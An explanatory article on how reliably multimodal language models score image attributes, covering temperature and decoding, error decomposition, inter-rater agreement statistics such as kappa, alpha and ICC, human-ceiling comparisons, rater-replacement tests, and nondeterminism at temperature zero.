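# How reliable are large language models as labellers of image attributes?

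## How a language model scores an image, and what "reliable" can mean

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. When given a photograph of a street and asked to rate how wealthy the street looks from 0 to 10, it returns a number. Researchers and companies now use such numbers where they once used ratings from people. A labeller is a model used this way to assign a score or a category to an image. The attribute is the property it scores, such as the apparent wealth of a street, the brightness of a picture or the quality of a drawing. The rubric is the written instructions that define the attribute, the scale and the meaning of each score.

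Researchers are interested in using language models to label images mostly because it could save time and money. Psychologists who study how people sort objects into categories need to know how each object looks to people, and asking people to judge the similarity of every pair in a set of 1,000 objects takes something like a million judgments. Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, therefore tested models as raters of 360 rock photographs that groups of people had already rated on attributes such as lightness and shininess. A model's rating costs less than a person's. Sending a 1024 × 1024 pixel image costs about half a cent according to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, not counting the text of the rubric and the answer.

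Other fields have their own reasons to label images. Street audits record the state of buildings and pavements, and in *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026), multimodal models rated the condition of buildings from 1 to 5 on 1,281 street-view images. In medicine, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues' *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) had models score clock faces drawn by older people, a bedside test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Developers of image generators need to evaluate thousands of outputs, and OpenAI's *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (2026) has a model grade them, using pass-or-fail checks for requirements such as correct text and 0–5 scores for qualities such as layout. Labels are also used in training data. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes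 a multimodal model that captions pictures for an image generator and, in the same pass, records their type, their style and any watermark.

### From photograph to score

Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, used Google's gemini-2.5-flash to score thousands of Google Street View photographs from five US cities. Each request contained one 640 × 640 pixel photograph and one rubric with twelve attributes, including "wealthy". The rubric scored each attribute from 0 to 10 and described what 0, 5 and 10 meant. Tan also asked the model to name the visible evidence for every score and return its answer as JSON, a machine-readable text format.

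A language model operates on tokens, which for text are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. Images must also be converted into tokens, and providers do this differently. OpenAI's documented method for its recent models divides the picture into squares 32 pixels on a side and counts one token per square, before a multiplier for billing. A picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels takes 1,024 squares, and a frame of the size Tan used would take 400. The system shrinks large pictures first. At the "high" detail setting of gpt-6-astra, a limit of 2,500 squares reduces a photograph of 2048 × 2048 pixels to 1600 × 1600. Shrinking can make small lettering on a shop sign illegible before the model scores the image, and OpenAI recommends its "original" setting for small text and small objects.

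The model turns every token, from image or text, into a long list of numbers. Its layers combine these lists, so the list for the word "wealthy" in the rubric can include information from the squares that show a new façade or a broken window. The model then outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. When the text reaches the place where the "wealthy" score belongs, nearly all the probability is on numbers. Suppose that 6 has a probability of 46%, 7 has 38%, 5 has 12% and 8 has 4%.

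Deterministic decoding means always taking the most probable next token, which here gives 6. Users request it, as Tan did, by setting the temperature to zero. The temperature controls how randomly the software picks among the candidates. If the software instead drew at random using the unchanged probabilities, the same photograph would receive a 7 in nearly four requests out of ten. The score of 6 alone doesn't show how likely a 7 was. If the provider discloses the probabilities, a researcher can multiply each candidate score by its probability and add the results, which here gives 6.34.

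Dickson and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the rock photographs, averaging over the twenty most probable answers. The correlation with the average human rating rose on eight of the ten attributes, mostly by a little. The largest gain was on smoothness, from 0.68 to 0.75. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) could apply the method only to GPT-4o, because the software they used to run the other models did not expose the probabilities, so they had to take a single whole number from each of those models.

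Probabilities at the score are also harder to interpret when the model writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning may contain other digits ("Step 2", "5 charts"), so *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) describes searching for the marker "Score:", then for a digit near the words "score" or "rating", and otherwise taking the last valid digit in the text. More importantly, each probability is conditional on everything already written. Once the text contains "well-kept façades, new cars, mature trees", a high score may be almost certain, but another run might have mentioned the cracked pavement, which would have changed the probabilities. A sharp peak at the score is therefore little guide to how far a second run's score could be from the first.

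### What would make a score correct

Some attributes can be checked. A closer look or a second photograph can show whether a person is wearing eyeglasses. Beauty can't be checked this way because it exists in people's judgments, so a researcher who wants a "true" beauty score has to build one from those judgments, usually by averaging them. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) makes the same distinction between objective and subjective labelling. Its experiments use text from education, but the argument also applies to images. When an attribute depends on interpretation, even trained people will not agree perfectly, and some of a model's disagreement with them comes from the task.

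"Wealthy" can refer to household income or to how wealthy a street looks. For income, the correct answer comes from census records, and the photograph is only indirect evidence. For appearance, the correct answer is what people would say when they see the street. A labeller could do well on one and badly on the other, for instance on a street of shabby but very expensive houses, so the rubric and the comparison data have to refer to the same target.

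The average of many people's ratings can be a fairly stable target even when individuals disagree. In the study by Dickson and colleagues, twenty people rated how organised the texture of pictured rocks looked, one of the study's vaguer attributes. A single person's ratings correlated on average at only 0.66 with the mean of the other nineteen. When the researchers split the twenty people at random into two groups of ten, the groups' averages correlated at 0.89. Averaging had largely cancelled out individual taste, leaving a measure of how these pictures look to people like the raters.

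An average rating reflects the people who gave it. For *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025), Mushkani collected judgments of 100 Montreal street scenes from twelve residents recruited through community organisations, and warns that other groups could judge differently. An average also hides how much people disagree. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o rated how pleasant photographs are, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the human averages. But twenty separate runs of the model, with randomness switched on, differed from one another less than people did. GPT-4o's ratings are therefore useful for estimating the typical reaction to a photograph, but they mislead a researcher who wants to know which photographs people disagree about.

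### Repeatability, agreement and validity

Repeatability is how closely a labeller's scores match when it scores the same thing again. Agreement is how closely the scores of two raters, human or model, match on the same images; coefficients such as Cohen's kappa measure it. Validity is whether the score measures the attribute the user wants to measure. In ordinary speech, "reliable" can mean any of these, and a labeller can have one without the others.

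A labeller that gives every street a 5 is perfectly repeatable but useless. If most streets in a city truly lie between 4 and 6, its scores will seldom be wrong by more than a point, so a test that measures only the size of its errors can miss the problem. The test must also check whether the labeller can tell one street from another.

Repeatability also depends on whether the photograph or the street is being scored. When Tan sent the model identical photographs more than once in one batch of requests, the scores differed by an average of 0.01 points across the twelve attributes. Scores for two photographs of the same unchanged street, taken on different visits, differed by 0.80 points, and scores for two different streets in the same city differed by 1.19. The procedure was therefore almost perfectly repeatable for photographs, but its scores for the same street differed between visits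 by two-thirds as much as scores for different streets.

High agreement can come from a shared mistake. Two raters who both take graffiti as a sign of poverty will give matching low wealth scores to an expensive arts district, and comparing their scores won't reveal the error. Tan made digitally altered copies of 150 clear street photographs, adding fog, blur, rain and poorer image quality, then had three models from different companies score the originals and the copies. In all three models, every statistically detectable change in an attribute's average score was towards a worse-looking street. The streets themselves hadn't changed, so as measurements of the streets, these changes were errors that all three models shared. If the scores were meant to measure the impression a photograph makes, the changes might not be errors, since people may also find a foggy street gloomier.

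The opposite case is a noisy labeller that is right on average. For a street whose true value is 6, it returns 4, 8, 5, 7 and 6. Repeatability is low and any single score is a poor guide, but the mean is exactly right. Whether the noise matters depends on the use. Tan compared streets before and after redevelopment, and against unchanged streets. Across the whole group, after allowing for differences between cities, redevelopment raised the "wealthy" score by 0.20 points, a clear result. But the changes in score were nearly useless for telling whether an individual street had been redeveloped. A redeveloped street showed a larger overall change than an unchanged one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

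### The parts of a score

A simple sum separates these cases:

score = true value + shift common to all images + shift for this group or kind of image + random error

Take a street whose true value is 6. The labeller scores everything one point too low, and it takes a further half point off streets photographed in winter. On this request the random error happens to be +0.8, so the total is 5.3, which a whole-number scale records as 5. The random part changes from score to score. The two shifts are systematic error: they run in one direction for all images or for some of them, and they stay in place however often the labeller repeats the work. (Xu and colleagues use "systematic error" for something else, the ambiguity in the task itself.)

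Averaging reduces only the random error. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of 25 independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√25, or 0.2 points. For the winter street, the mean settles near 4.5, which is precise but still 1.5 points too low.

Shifting every image's score by the same amount does not change the ranking. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), people's ratings averaged 2.95, close to the scale midpoint of 3, while the models' averages ranged from 1.79 to 2.19. Most models' scores still correlated strongly with the human ones. However, most of the models gave the majority of images a 1 or a 2, so a user who kept only images scoring 3 or more would discard many that people would keep. A user who has human ratings for a set of images can estimate the shift and add it back. This correction works only if the shift is the same for every image, which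 a gap between two averages cannot establish.

Shifts that depend on the kind of image are harder to correct. Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to give a 1 to clock drawings that human scorers had marked 0, and a 4 to drawings marked 5. Adding a constant to every score would improve one end of the scale and worsen the other. The two errors partly cancel in the average score, so checking only that average could miss both.

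A group of images may also share an error for reasons that lie outside the labeller. Street View cars photograph a city in campaigns, so many streets have the same season and similar light in their pictures. Let each error have standard deviation σ and let any two errors correlate at ρ. The mean of n of them then has standard deviation

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is zero, the error in the average change shrinks towards zero as the number of streets, n, grows. If ρ is positive, the error never falls below σ√ρ. In Tan's data, scores for unchanged streets changed between two visits with a typical standard deviation of 0.83 points, and the changes at streets from the same pair of campaigns had a correlation of only 0.06. Even that small correlation sets a floor of 0.83 × √0.06, or about 0.2 points, however many streets the researcher adds. To be detected with the usual statistical confidence,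 a change must be roughly three times the floor, or 0.6 points, but redevelopment moves a score by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

What counts as random therefore depends on what the researcher averages over. Tan had the model score pairs of photographs of unchanged streets with the twelve questions in four different orders. Averaging over the orders lowered the difference between the two photographs from 0.84 to 0.67 points, and with more orders it would level off near 0.6. The remaining difference comes from the photographs themselves, so it can be reduced by adding photographs from different campaigns but not by scoring the same files again.

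Comparing groups of images removes some errors that averaging scores does not. Later photographs of unchanged streets scored 0.12 points higher on "wealthy" than earlier ones, perhaps because the cameras had improved or because small repairs had gone unrecorded. Tan's redeveloped and unchanged streets had similar gaps between visits, a median of about a year and a half in both groups, so subtracting one group's change from the other's cancels this upward drift.

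## How agreement between raters is measured

To check a labeller, researchers have people score some of the same images and measure how closely the two sets of scores match. The same scores may show excellent agreement on one statistic and poor agreement on another. Much of the difference depends on how each statistic treats matches that occur by chance and cases where one rater scores higher than the other by a constant amount.

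### Matches and luck

Exact agreement is the share of images to which two raters give the same label. Suppose a person and a labeller each mark graffiti as present or absent in 100 street photographs. Both mark it present in 10 photographs and absent in 80. Only the person marks it present in five photographs, and only the labeller does in another five, so exact agreement is 90%.

That figure owes a lot to the rarity of graffiti. Each rater marked 15 photographs as "present". If both had handed out their marks at random, they would both have said "present" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases and both "absent" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, so luck alone would produce 74.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

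κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. A labeller that marked graffiti absent in all 100 photographs would agree with the person on 85 of them and have a kappa of 0.

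If the raters agree on "present" 45 times and "absent" 45 times in another 100 photographs, with the same ten disagreements, exact agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement is only 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. The labeller differed from the person ten times in both sets, but those differences matter more when graffiti is rare. In the first set, the labeller found 10 of the 15 photographs in which the person saw graffiti, compared with 45 of 50 in the balanced set. Kappas from sets with different mixtures of images are therefore hard to compare, and publishing the four counts lets readers judge for themselves.

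For graded scores, plain kappa is too strict, because a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Many studies report agreement within one point instead, but luck inflates that figure badly. On a five-point scale, a labeller that answers 3 every time is within one point of every human score from 2 to 4. Weighted kappa keeps the correction for chance and makes larger gaps cost more:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

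With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the gap between two ratings, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement, compared with three times as much under linear weights. The choice can change kappa a great deal, as the example below shows, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret if the report doesn't state the weights.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who scored the same images. In many studies each image has a different handful of raters, and Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice there. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, use it because it accepts any number of raters, missing scores, and both categories and ordered scales. The formula is

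α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between scores of the same image and D_e is the disagreement one would expect from drawing pairs of scores at random out of the whole pool. As with kappa, 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

The researcher still has to decide what counts as a disagreement. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) computed alpha for 30 attributes of the Montreal street scenes. One to three residents had described each scene. Some attributes allowed several answers, and Mushkani counted each set of answers as one category. Alpha is a strict measure for those attributes, because a resident who ticks "trees" and "benches" is counted as disagreeing completely with one who ticks only "trees".

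Measuring agreement also requires a rule for ties and refusals. When scoring the models, Mushkani excluded images on which the residents split evenly or the majority answered "not applicable". The accuracy figures therefore cover only images on which people reached a verdict, and these are probably the easier ones. Counting "not applicable" as an ordinary answer is also a problem, because a model and a group of people who both decline to judge are then counted as agreeing about the street.

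### Scores as numbers

Researchers often treat scores on a scale as plain numbers. Suppose a person gives five images the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and a labeller gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Here it is 1, even though the labeller never gave the same score as the person. Adding the same number to all the labeller's scores doesn't change the correlation, just as it doesn't change the ranking of the images. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation either.

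The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between images. It treats each score as a sum of an overall mean, an effect of the image, an effect of the rater (some raters are harsher) and leftover error. Writing σ² for the variance of each part, which is the square of its standard deviation, the two common forms are

ICC (consistency) = σ²_image / (σ²_image + σ²_error)

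ICC (absolute agreement) = σ²_image / (σ²_image + σ²_rater + σ²_error)

The consistency form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) excludes differences in harshness between raters, and the absolute-agreement form counts them as error. An analysis of variance on the ratings of n images by k raters gives a mean square (MS) for images, raters and error. The variance estimates are then σ²_image = (MS_image − MS_error) / k, σ²_rater = (MS_rater − MS_error) / n and σ²_error = MS_error. In the example the mean squares are 5, 2.5 and 0, so the variances are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The consistency ICC is 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 2.5 / 3 = 0.83.

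Both the ICC and the Pearson correlation depend on how varied the images are. Suppose the raters' error has a variance of 1. Across a whole city, where the variance between streets is 4, the consistency ICC is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Within one uniform neighbourhood, where the variance between streets is 0.25, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, even though the labeller is just as accurate there.

Other measures are expressed in the units of the scale. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between two raters' scores. Like agreement within one point, it is not corrected for chance. Bland–Altman analysis reports the mean signed gap, which shows how much higher or lower one rater scores on average, and limits of agreement 1.96 standard deviations either side of that mean. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between the limits.

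The table adds a second labeller, which swaps the order of neighbouring images but does not score higher or lower than the person on average. The person's scores are 1 to 5 in both cases.

| Measure | Labeller one point too high (2, 3, 4, 5, 6) | Labeller swaps neighbours (1, 3, 2, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.19 | 0.00 |
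| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Bland–Altman mean and limits | +1.0 (1.0 to 1.0) | 0.0 (−2.0 to 2.0) |

Both labellers have the same weighted kappa and the same absolute-agreement ICC, but subtracting one point from the first labeller's scores would give it perfect agreement, while no such correction would work for the second. Telling them apart requires both a consistency measure and the mean difference. Kappa also depends on the weights, and the first labeller's falls from 0.80 to 0.44 with linear weights.

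Real scores show the same pattern. Kim, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, had two instructors and an OpenAI model grade 930 written student answers, without images. They fitted a straight-line correction for each course on 70% of the answers and applied it to the rest. The mean absolute error fell from 1.62 to 1.22 points out of 15, but the consistency ICC rose only from 0.774 to 0.782.

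Individual differences can also be large when the mean difference is small. In the same study, the model's total was on average 0.1 points below the mean of the two instructors, but the limits of agreement ran from 4.2 points below to 4.0 points above. That spread hardly matters for a course average, but it does for a student near the pass mark.

### The human ceiling

A correlation of 0.8 between a labeller and people could be poor or excellent, depending on how well people agree with one another. The level of agreement among people is called the human ceiling, and researchers usually estimate it in one of two ways. They either compare each person's ratings with the mean of the others' ratings, or repeatedly split the group into random halves and correlate the mean ratings of the two halves. The two methods can give very different estimates for the same people.

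The reason is that averaging cancels individual error. Suppose every score is a shared impression of the image plus the rater's own random error, and the two have equal variance. Two people's scores then correlate at 0.5, which is the reliability of a single rater. The mean of k raters keeps the whole shared part and has only 1/k of the error variance. The Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability:

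R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5 and ten raters, this is 5 / 5.5 = 0.91.

One more person would correlate with that ten-person mean at √(0.5 × 0.91), or 0.67, and the mean of a second group of ten would correlate with it at 0.91. A labeller whose scores correlate with the shared impression at 0.85 would correlate with the ten-person mean at 0.85 × √0.91, or 0.81. Its makers could truthfully report that it predicts the group better than the average person does, although a second group would do much better. The labeller is equivalent to between two and three raters, because its reliability of 0.85², or 0.72, falls between the formula's values for two raters (0.67) and three (0.75).

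A labeller could correlate with the first group's mean more strongly than the second group does. If it returned the shared impression exactly, the correlation would be √0.91, or about 0.95.

The rock ratings by Dickson and colleagues fit this account well. The correlation of 0.89 between their two groups of ten implies a single-rater reliability of 0.45. The formula then predicts that one person should correlate at 0.65 with the mean of nineteen others, almost exactly the 0.66 they observed. A labeller would therefore look much better when judged against the 0.66 than against the 0.89.

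One way to test a labeller is to check whether it agrees with a group of raters as closely as a person left out of that group does. This comparison favours a labeller that behaves like an average. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proves the extreme case, that a labeller returning the mean of all the human scores would, on every image, be at least as close to the remaining people as the left-out person is.

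Comparing the labeller with the raters' mean, but the raters with each other, makes the labeller look even better. In the grading study by Kim and colleagues, the ICC between the model and the mean of the two instructors' scores was higher than the ICC between the instructors on all five criteria. For the total score, the study also compared the model with each instructor separately, and those ICCs were 0.70 and 0.77, below the 0.82 between the instructors. On the criterion called "quality", the instructors' ICC with each other was −0.04, so their scores showed no agreement. The model's ICC with their mean was still 0.54, but this is not evidence that the model measured quality, because the mean combined two unrelated opinions.

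The ceiling also has to use the same statistic and target as the score it limits. In *SANEval*, Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) rated generated images with a program that combines an object detector and a multimodal model, then correlated the program's scores with the mean ratings of four people on 500 images. The correlation was 0.22 with the human means rounded to whole numbers and 0.10 without rounding. The four people's alpha was 0.85, but the researchers point out that this sets no ceiling for a correlation. Alpha measures how closely individual raters agree with one another, whereas the program's scores were compared with the raters' average.

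The ceiling on agreement also differs between attributes. In Montreal, the models tended to agree more with the residents on attributes where the residents agreed more with each other. Mushkani concludes that studies should report human reliability for each attribute alongside the model's score. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a score is low because the model misreads the picture or because the attribute has no settled meaning.

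### Agreeing as well as people do

People often argue that a labeller can replace human raters if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. This argument has some merit, because a stricter standard would require more agreement than people achieve. It works well if the user would otherwise have paid for a single human score per image and the labeller's errors are as random as a person's.

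Pairwise agreement can hide a labeller's weakness if its errors are systematic. When raters' shared impression and random error have equal variance, two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. A labeller whose errors are just as large but fixed by the picture, such as one that always marks down streets photographed in winter, also correlates at 0.5 with a person. But the mean of ten people's ratings correlates at 0.95 with the shared impression, while the mean of ten runs of the labeller correlates at only 0.71, no better than a single run, because averaging doesn't remove errors that repeat in every run.

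When human raters agree little with each other, a model needs little agreement with them to be judged equally good. *AI Judges in Design*, by Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, compared multimodal models with two experts who had rated sketches of milk frothers from 1 to 6. On creativity, the experts' weighted kappa with each other was 0.24, and their scores differed by 1.26 points on average. OpenAI's o3 model, after seeing nine rated examples, reached 0.24 with one expert and 0.15 with the other. Under the study's rule, a model is as good as an expert on a measure if it comes within 20% of the figure for the two experts, so a kappa of 0.19 is enough for creativity.

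Matching one of these experts is a modest achievement, because a single expert's ratings are very noisy. The experts' ICC was also 0.24, and by the Spearman–Brown formula it would take about 13 of them to produce a mean rating with a reliability of 0.8.

High overall agreement can hide errors on rare images. Suppose that one building photograph in a hundred shows a dangerous crack, and a labeller misses every crack but otherwise matches the inspectors. It agrees with them 99% of the time. Its kappa is 0, but only if the test contains a cracked building, and a random sample of 100 photographs has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. To estimate a detection rate of around 90% to within ten percentage points, a researcher needs about 35 cracked buildings, which would take some 3,500 randomly chosen photographs, so seeking out cracked buildings is much less work.

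### Tests for replacing a rater

Several groups have turned the replacement argument into a formal test. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because a small study may fail to detect a real difference between a labeller and people. In an equivalence test, the researcher instead fixes a margin in advance, and the labeller passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than that margin in either direction.

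A test that compares average scores can pass two raters who disagree on individual sketches. Edwards and colleagues tested whether the average difference between two raters' scores was within one point. One of their trained novices passed despite a weighted kappa of −0.01 with the first expert on creativity, which is no better than chance. The novice's individual scores ranged from 4.5 points below the expert's to 2.7 above, but they averaged only 0.88 points lower. With about 875 sketches, the uncertainty in that average was small enough to place it inside the one-point margin, and adding more sketches would only make such a pass more certain.

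In work on text labels, He and colleagues apply equivalence testing to alpha instead. They compute alpha for a group of people, then recompute it with the model replacing each person in turn. To estimate how much alpha varies by chance, they repeat this on 300 random redraws of the items (the bootstrap). The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) and failed on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). Such a test also rejects a labeller that improves agreement, which suits a study of how much people differ but usually not someone who wants one good score per image.

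The test by Calderon and colleagues compares the model with each person separately. For each image, it checks whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining raters, and a tie counts as a win for both. The model beats the person if its share of wins is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the people. One of the paper's ten data sets contains images of skin lesions that students had scored for features such as the number of colours. Four multimodal models had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.67 to 0.73, but they beat anywhere from none to all of the six students.

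The verdict depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. Above 0.3, nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every data set, and below 0.05 nearly all failed. They also warn that a model can pass undeservedly if the human raters chosen are weak or if one score dominates. In a set of text summaries where 89% of the majority scores were 5, a model that always answered 5 would pass. To correct for a dominant score, they propose giving more weight to images with rare scores.

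Leaving out one person at a time requires the same people to score many of the same images, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The test repeatedly resamples the images at random. Each time, it takes three human scores per image and computes alpha, then replaces one of the three with the labeller's score and computes alpha again. The labeller passes if, in at least 95% of resamples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, 1 − α. For example, if the human alpha is 0.6, the drop must be less than 0.04.

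Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts on one set of small photographs because the contents were known. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The permitted drop grows as people agree less, so a poor labeller can pass when human agreement is low. On a set of preferences between generated images, human alpha was only 0.12 and the test allowed a drop of 0.09, which would leave almost no agreement. In simulations, a labeller that answered at random began to pass once human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, and warn that the test cannot detect errors that the labeller shares with people.

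All these tests need few images. Calderon and colleagues set a minimum of 30 images and three raters, and found that 50 to 100 images usually suffice with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1. In simulations of the test by Omar and colleagues, 88% of labellers that were truly better than the people passed with 100 images, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of worse labellers passed at any sample size.

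These numbers are enough for one verdict on one attribute, for images like those in the sample. A labeller can pass overall but fail for some of the people it is meant to replace. On a set of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the human raters together, but only one passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. To check that the verdict holds for every group of raters, or for both summer and winter photographs, a user has to collect enough scores to run the test separately in each.

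## What temperature does, and why zero does not guarantee the same label

The measures in the previous section treat each label as fixed, but a second request for the same image can return a different one. Researchers usually try to prevent this by setting the temperature to zero, which stops the software from picking tokens at random. Labels can still vary for other reasons, and even a consistent label can be wrong.

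### The temperature formula

For every token that could come next, the model computes a number called a logit. A larger logit means a more probable token. The software turns the logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of candidate i and T is the temperature. The sum runs over all the candidates, so the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio between the probabilities of two candidates is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), which depends only on the temperature and the gap between their logits. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap.

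Suppose a labeller rates a drawing from 1 to 5, and at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 0.10 for a 3, 0.46 for a 4 and 0.44 for a 5. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The squares are 0.0100, 0.2116 and 0.1936, and dividing each by their sum, 0.4152, gives new probabilities of 0.02, 0.51 and 0.47. Raising the temperature to 2 takes square roots instead, then rescales in the same way.

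| Temperature | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 4.44 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 4.34 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 4.21 |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the candidate with the largest logit. The drawing always gets a 4, although a 5 was almost as probable.

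Moderately lowering the temperature makes labels only slightly more consistent for a close call like this one. Two separate requests return the same label 42% of the time at T = 1 and 48% of the time at T = 0.5. For a clearer drawing, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03, the same reduction raises agreement from 90% to 99.7%. The average label also changes with temperature, so two groups of images labelled at different temperatures may differ for that reason alone.

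At temperature zero, the label in the close call depends on a difference of only 0.044 between the logits of 4 and 5. If the logit of 4 falls by 0.03 and the logit of 5 rises by 0.03, the label changes from 4 to 5, while the probability-weighted mean of the scores at T = 1 moves only from 4.34 to 4.35.

Deterministic decoding may not return the label that the model gives most often when sampled. Suppose a model writes one remark about a street before scoring its wealth. It has a 40% chance of mentioning new cars, after which it gives a 7. It has a 35% chance of mentioning cracked pavement and a 25% chance of mentioning litter, and after either remark it gives a 5. Deterministic decoding always picks the remark about new cars and returns a 7, although 60% of random samples would end in a 5.

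### Why identical requests can differ at temperature zero

If the software always takes the largest logit, two identical requests can get different labels only if their logits differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the difference to rounding.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250, because the exact sum, 1253.4, has to be rounded. The total of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

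Thinking Machines found that when a language model answers a request, the software adds numbers in a fixed order as long as the job is the same. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time. Varying answers are commonly attributed to the chip's many cores finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but that happens only in some other programs.

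A server processes several requests together, in a batch, to make full use of the chip. When the batch is large, one core can add up a whole row of numbers. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a row among several cores and combine their partial sums. Splitting the row changes the order of the additions, and so the rounding. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see or control.

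Servers also process long requests in pieces and reuse stored results when many requests begin with the same text. Both practices can change the order of the additions, and they may well affect a labelling job that sends the same rubric with each of thousands of photographs.

The differences in the logits are tiny and don't change most labels. They can change the label when two candidates are nearly tied, as 4 and 5 were for the drawing. A labeller that writes its reasoning first has many more chances to reach such a tie, and a single changed word becomes part of the input for every later token.

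Thinking Machines measured the effect on text. They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, the model began to write that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and in "New York City" in the other eight.

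To remove it, they rewrote the model's basic operations so that the additions for a given request always happen in the same order, regardless of batch size or how the server splits the request. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

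The experiment probably overstates the problem for labellers that return only a number, because their answers can diverge in only one place. It better represents labellers that explain every score at length. Researchers who run a model themselves can install the fix, but customers of a commercial service can't. Even with the fix, a different chip or a new software version can change the results.

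### Same request, same label

The advice to use temperature zero for reliable labels is sound only if the same request returns the same label, a repeatable label agrees with good human judgment, and a label people agree with measures the intended attribute. The best tests of the first condition used models that judge text.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two written answers was better, on 29 questions where the answers were deliberately close in quality. Each model judged every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature zero. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict on a question. Between temperature 1 and temperature zero, it fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions,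 and on one of them half of the runs differed from the most common verdict.

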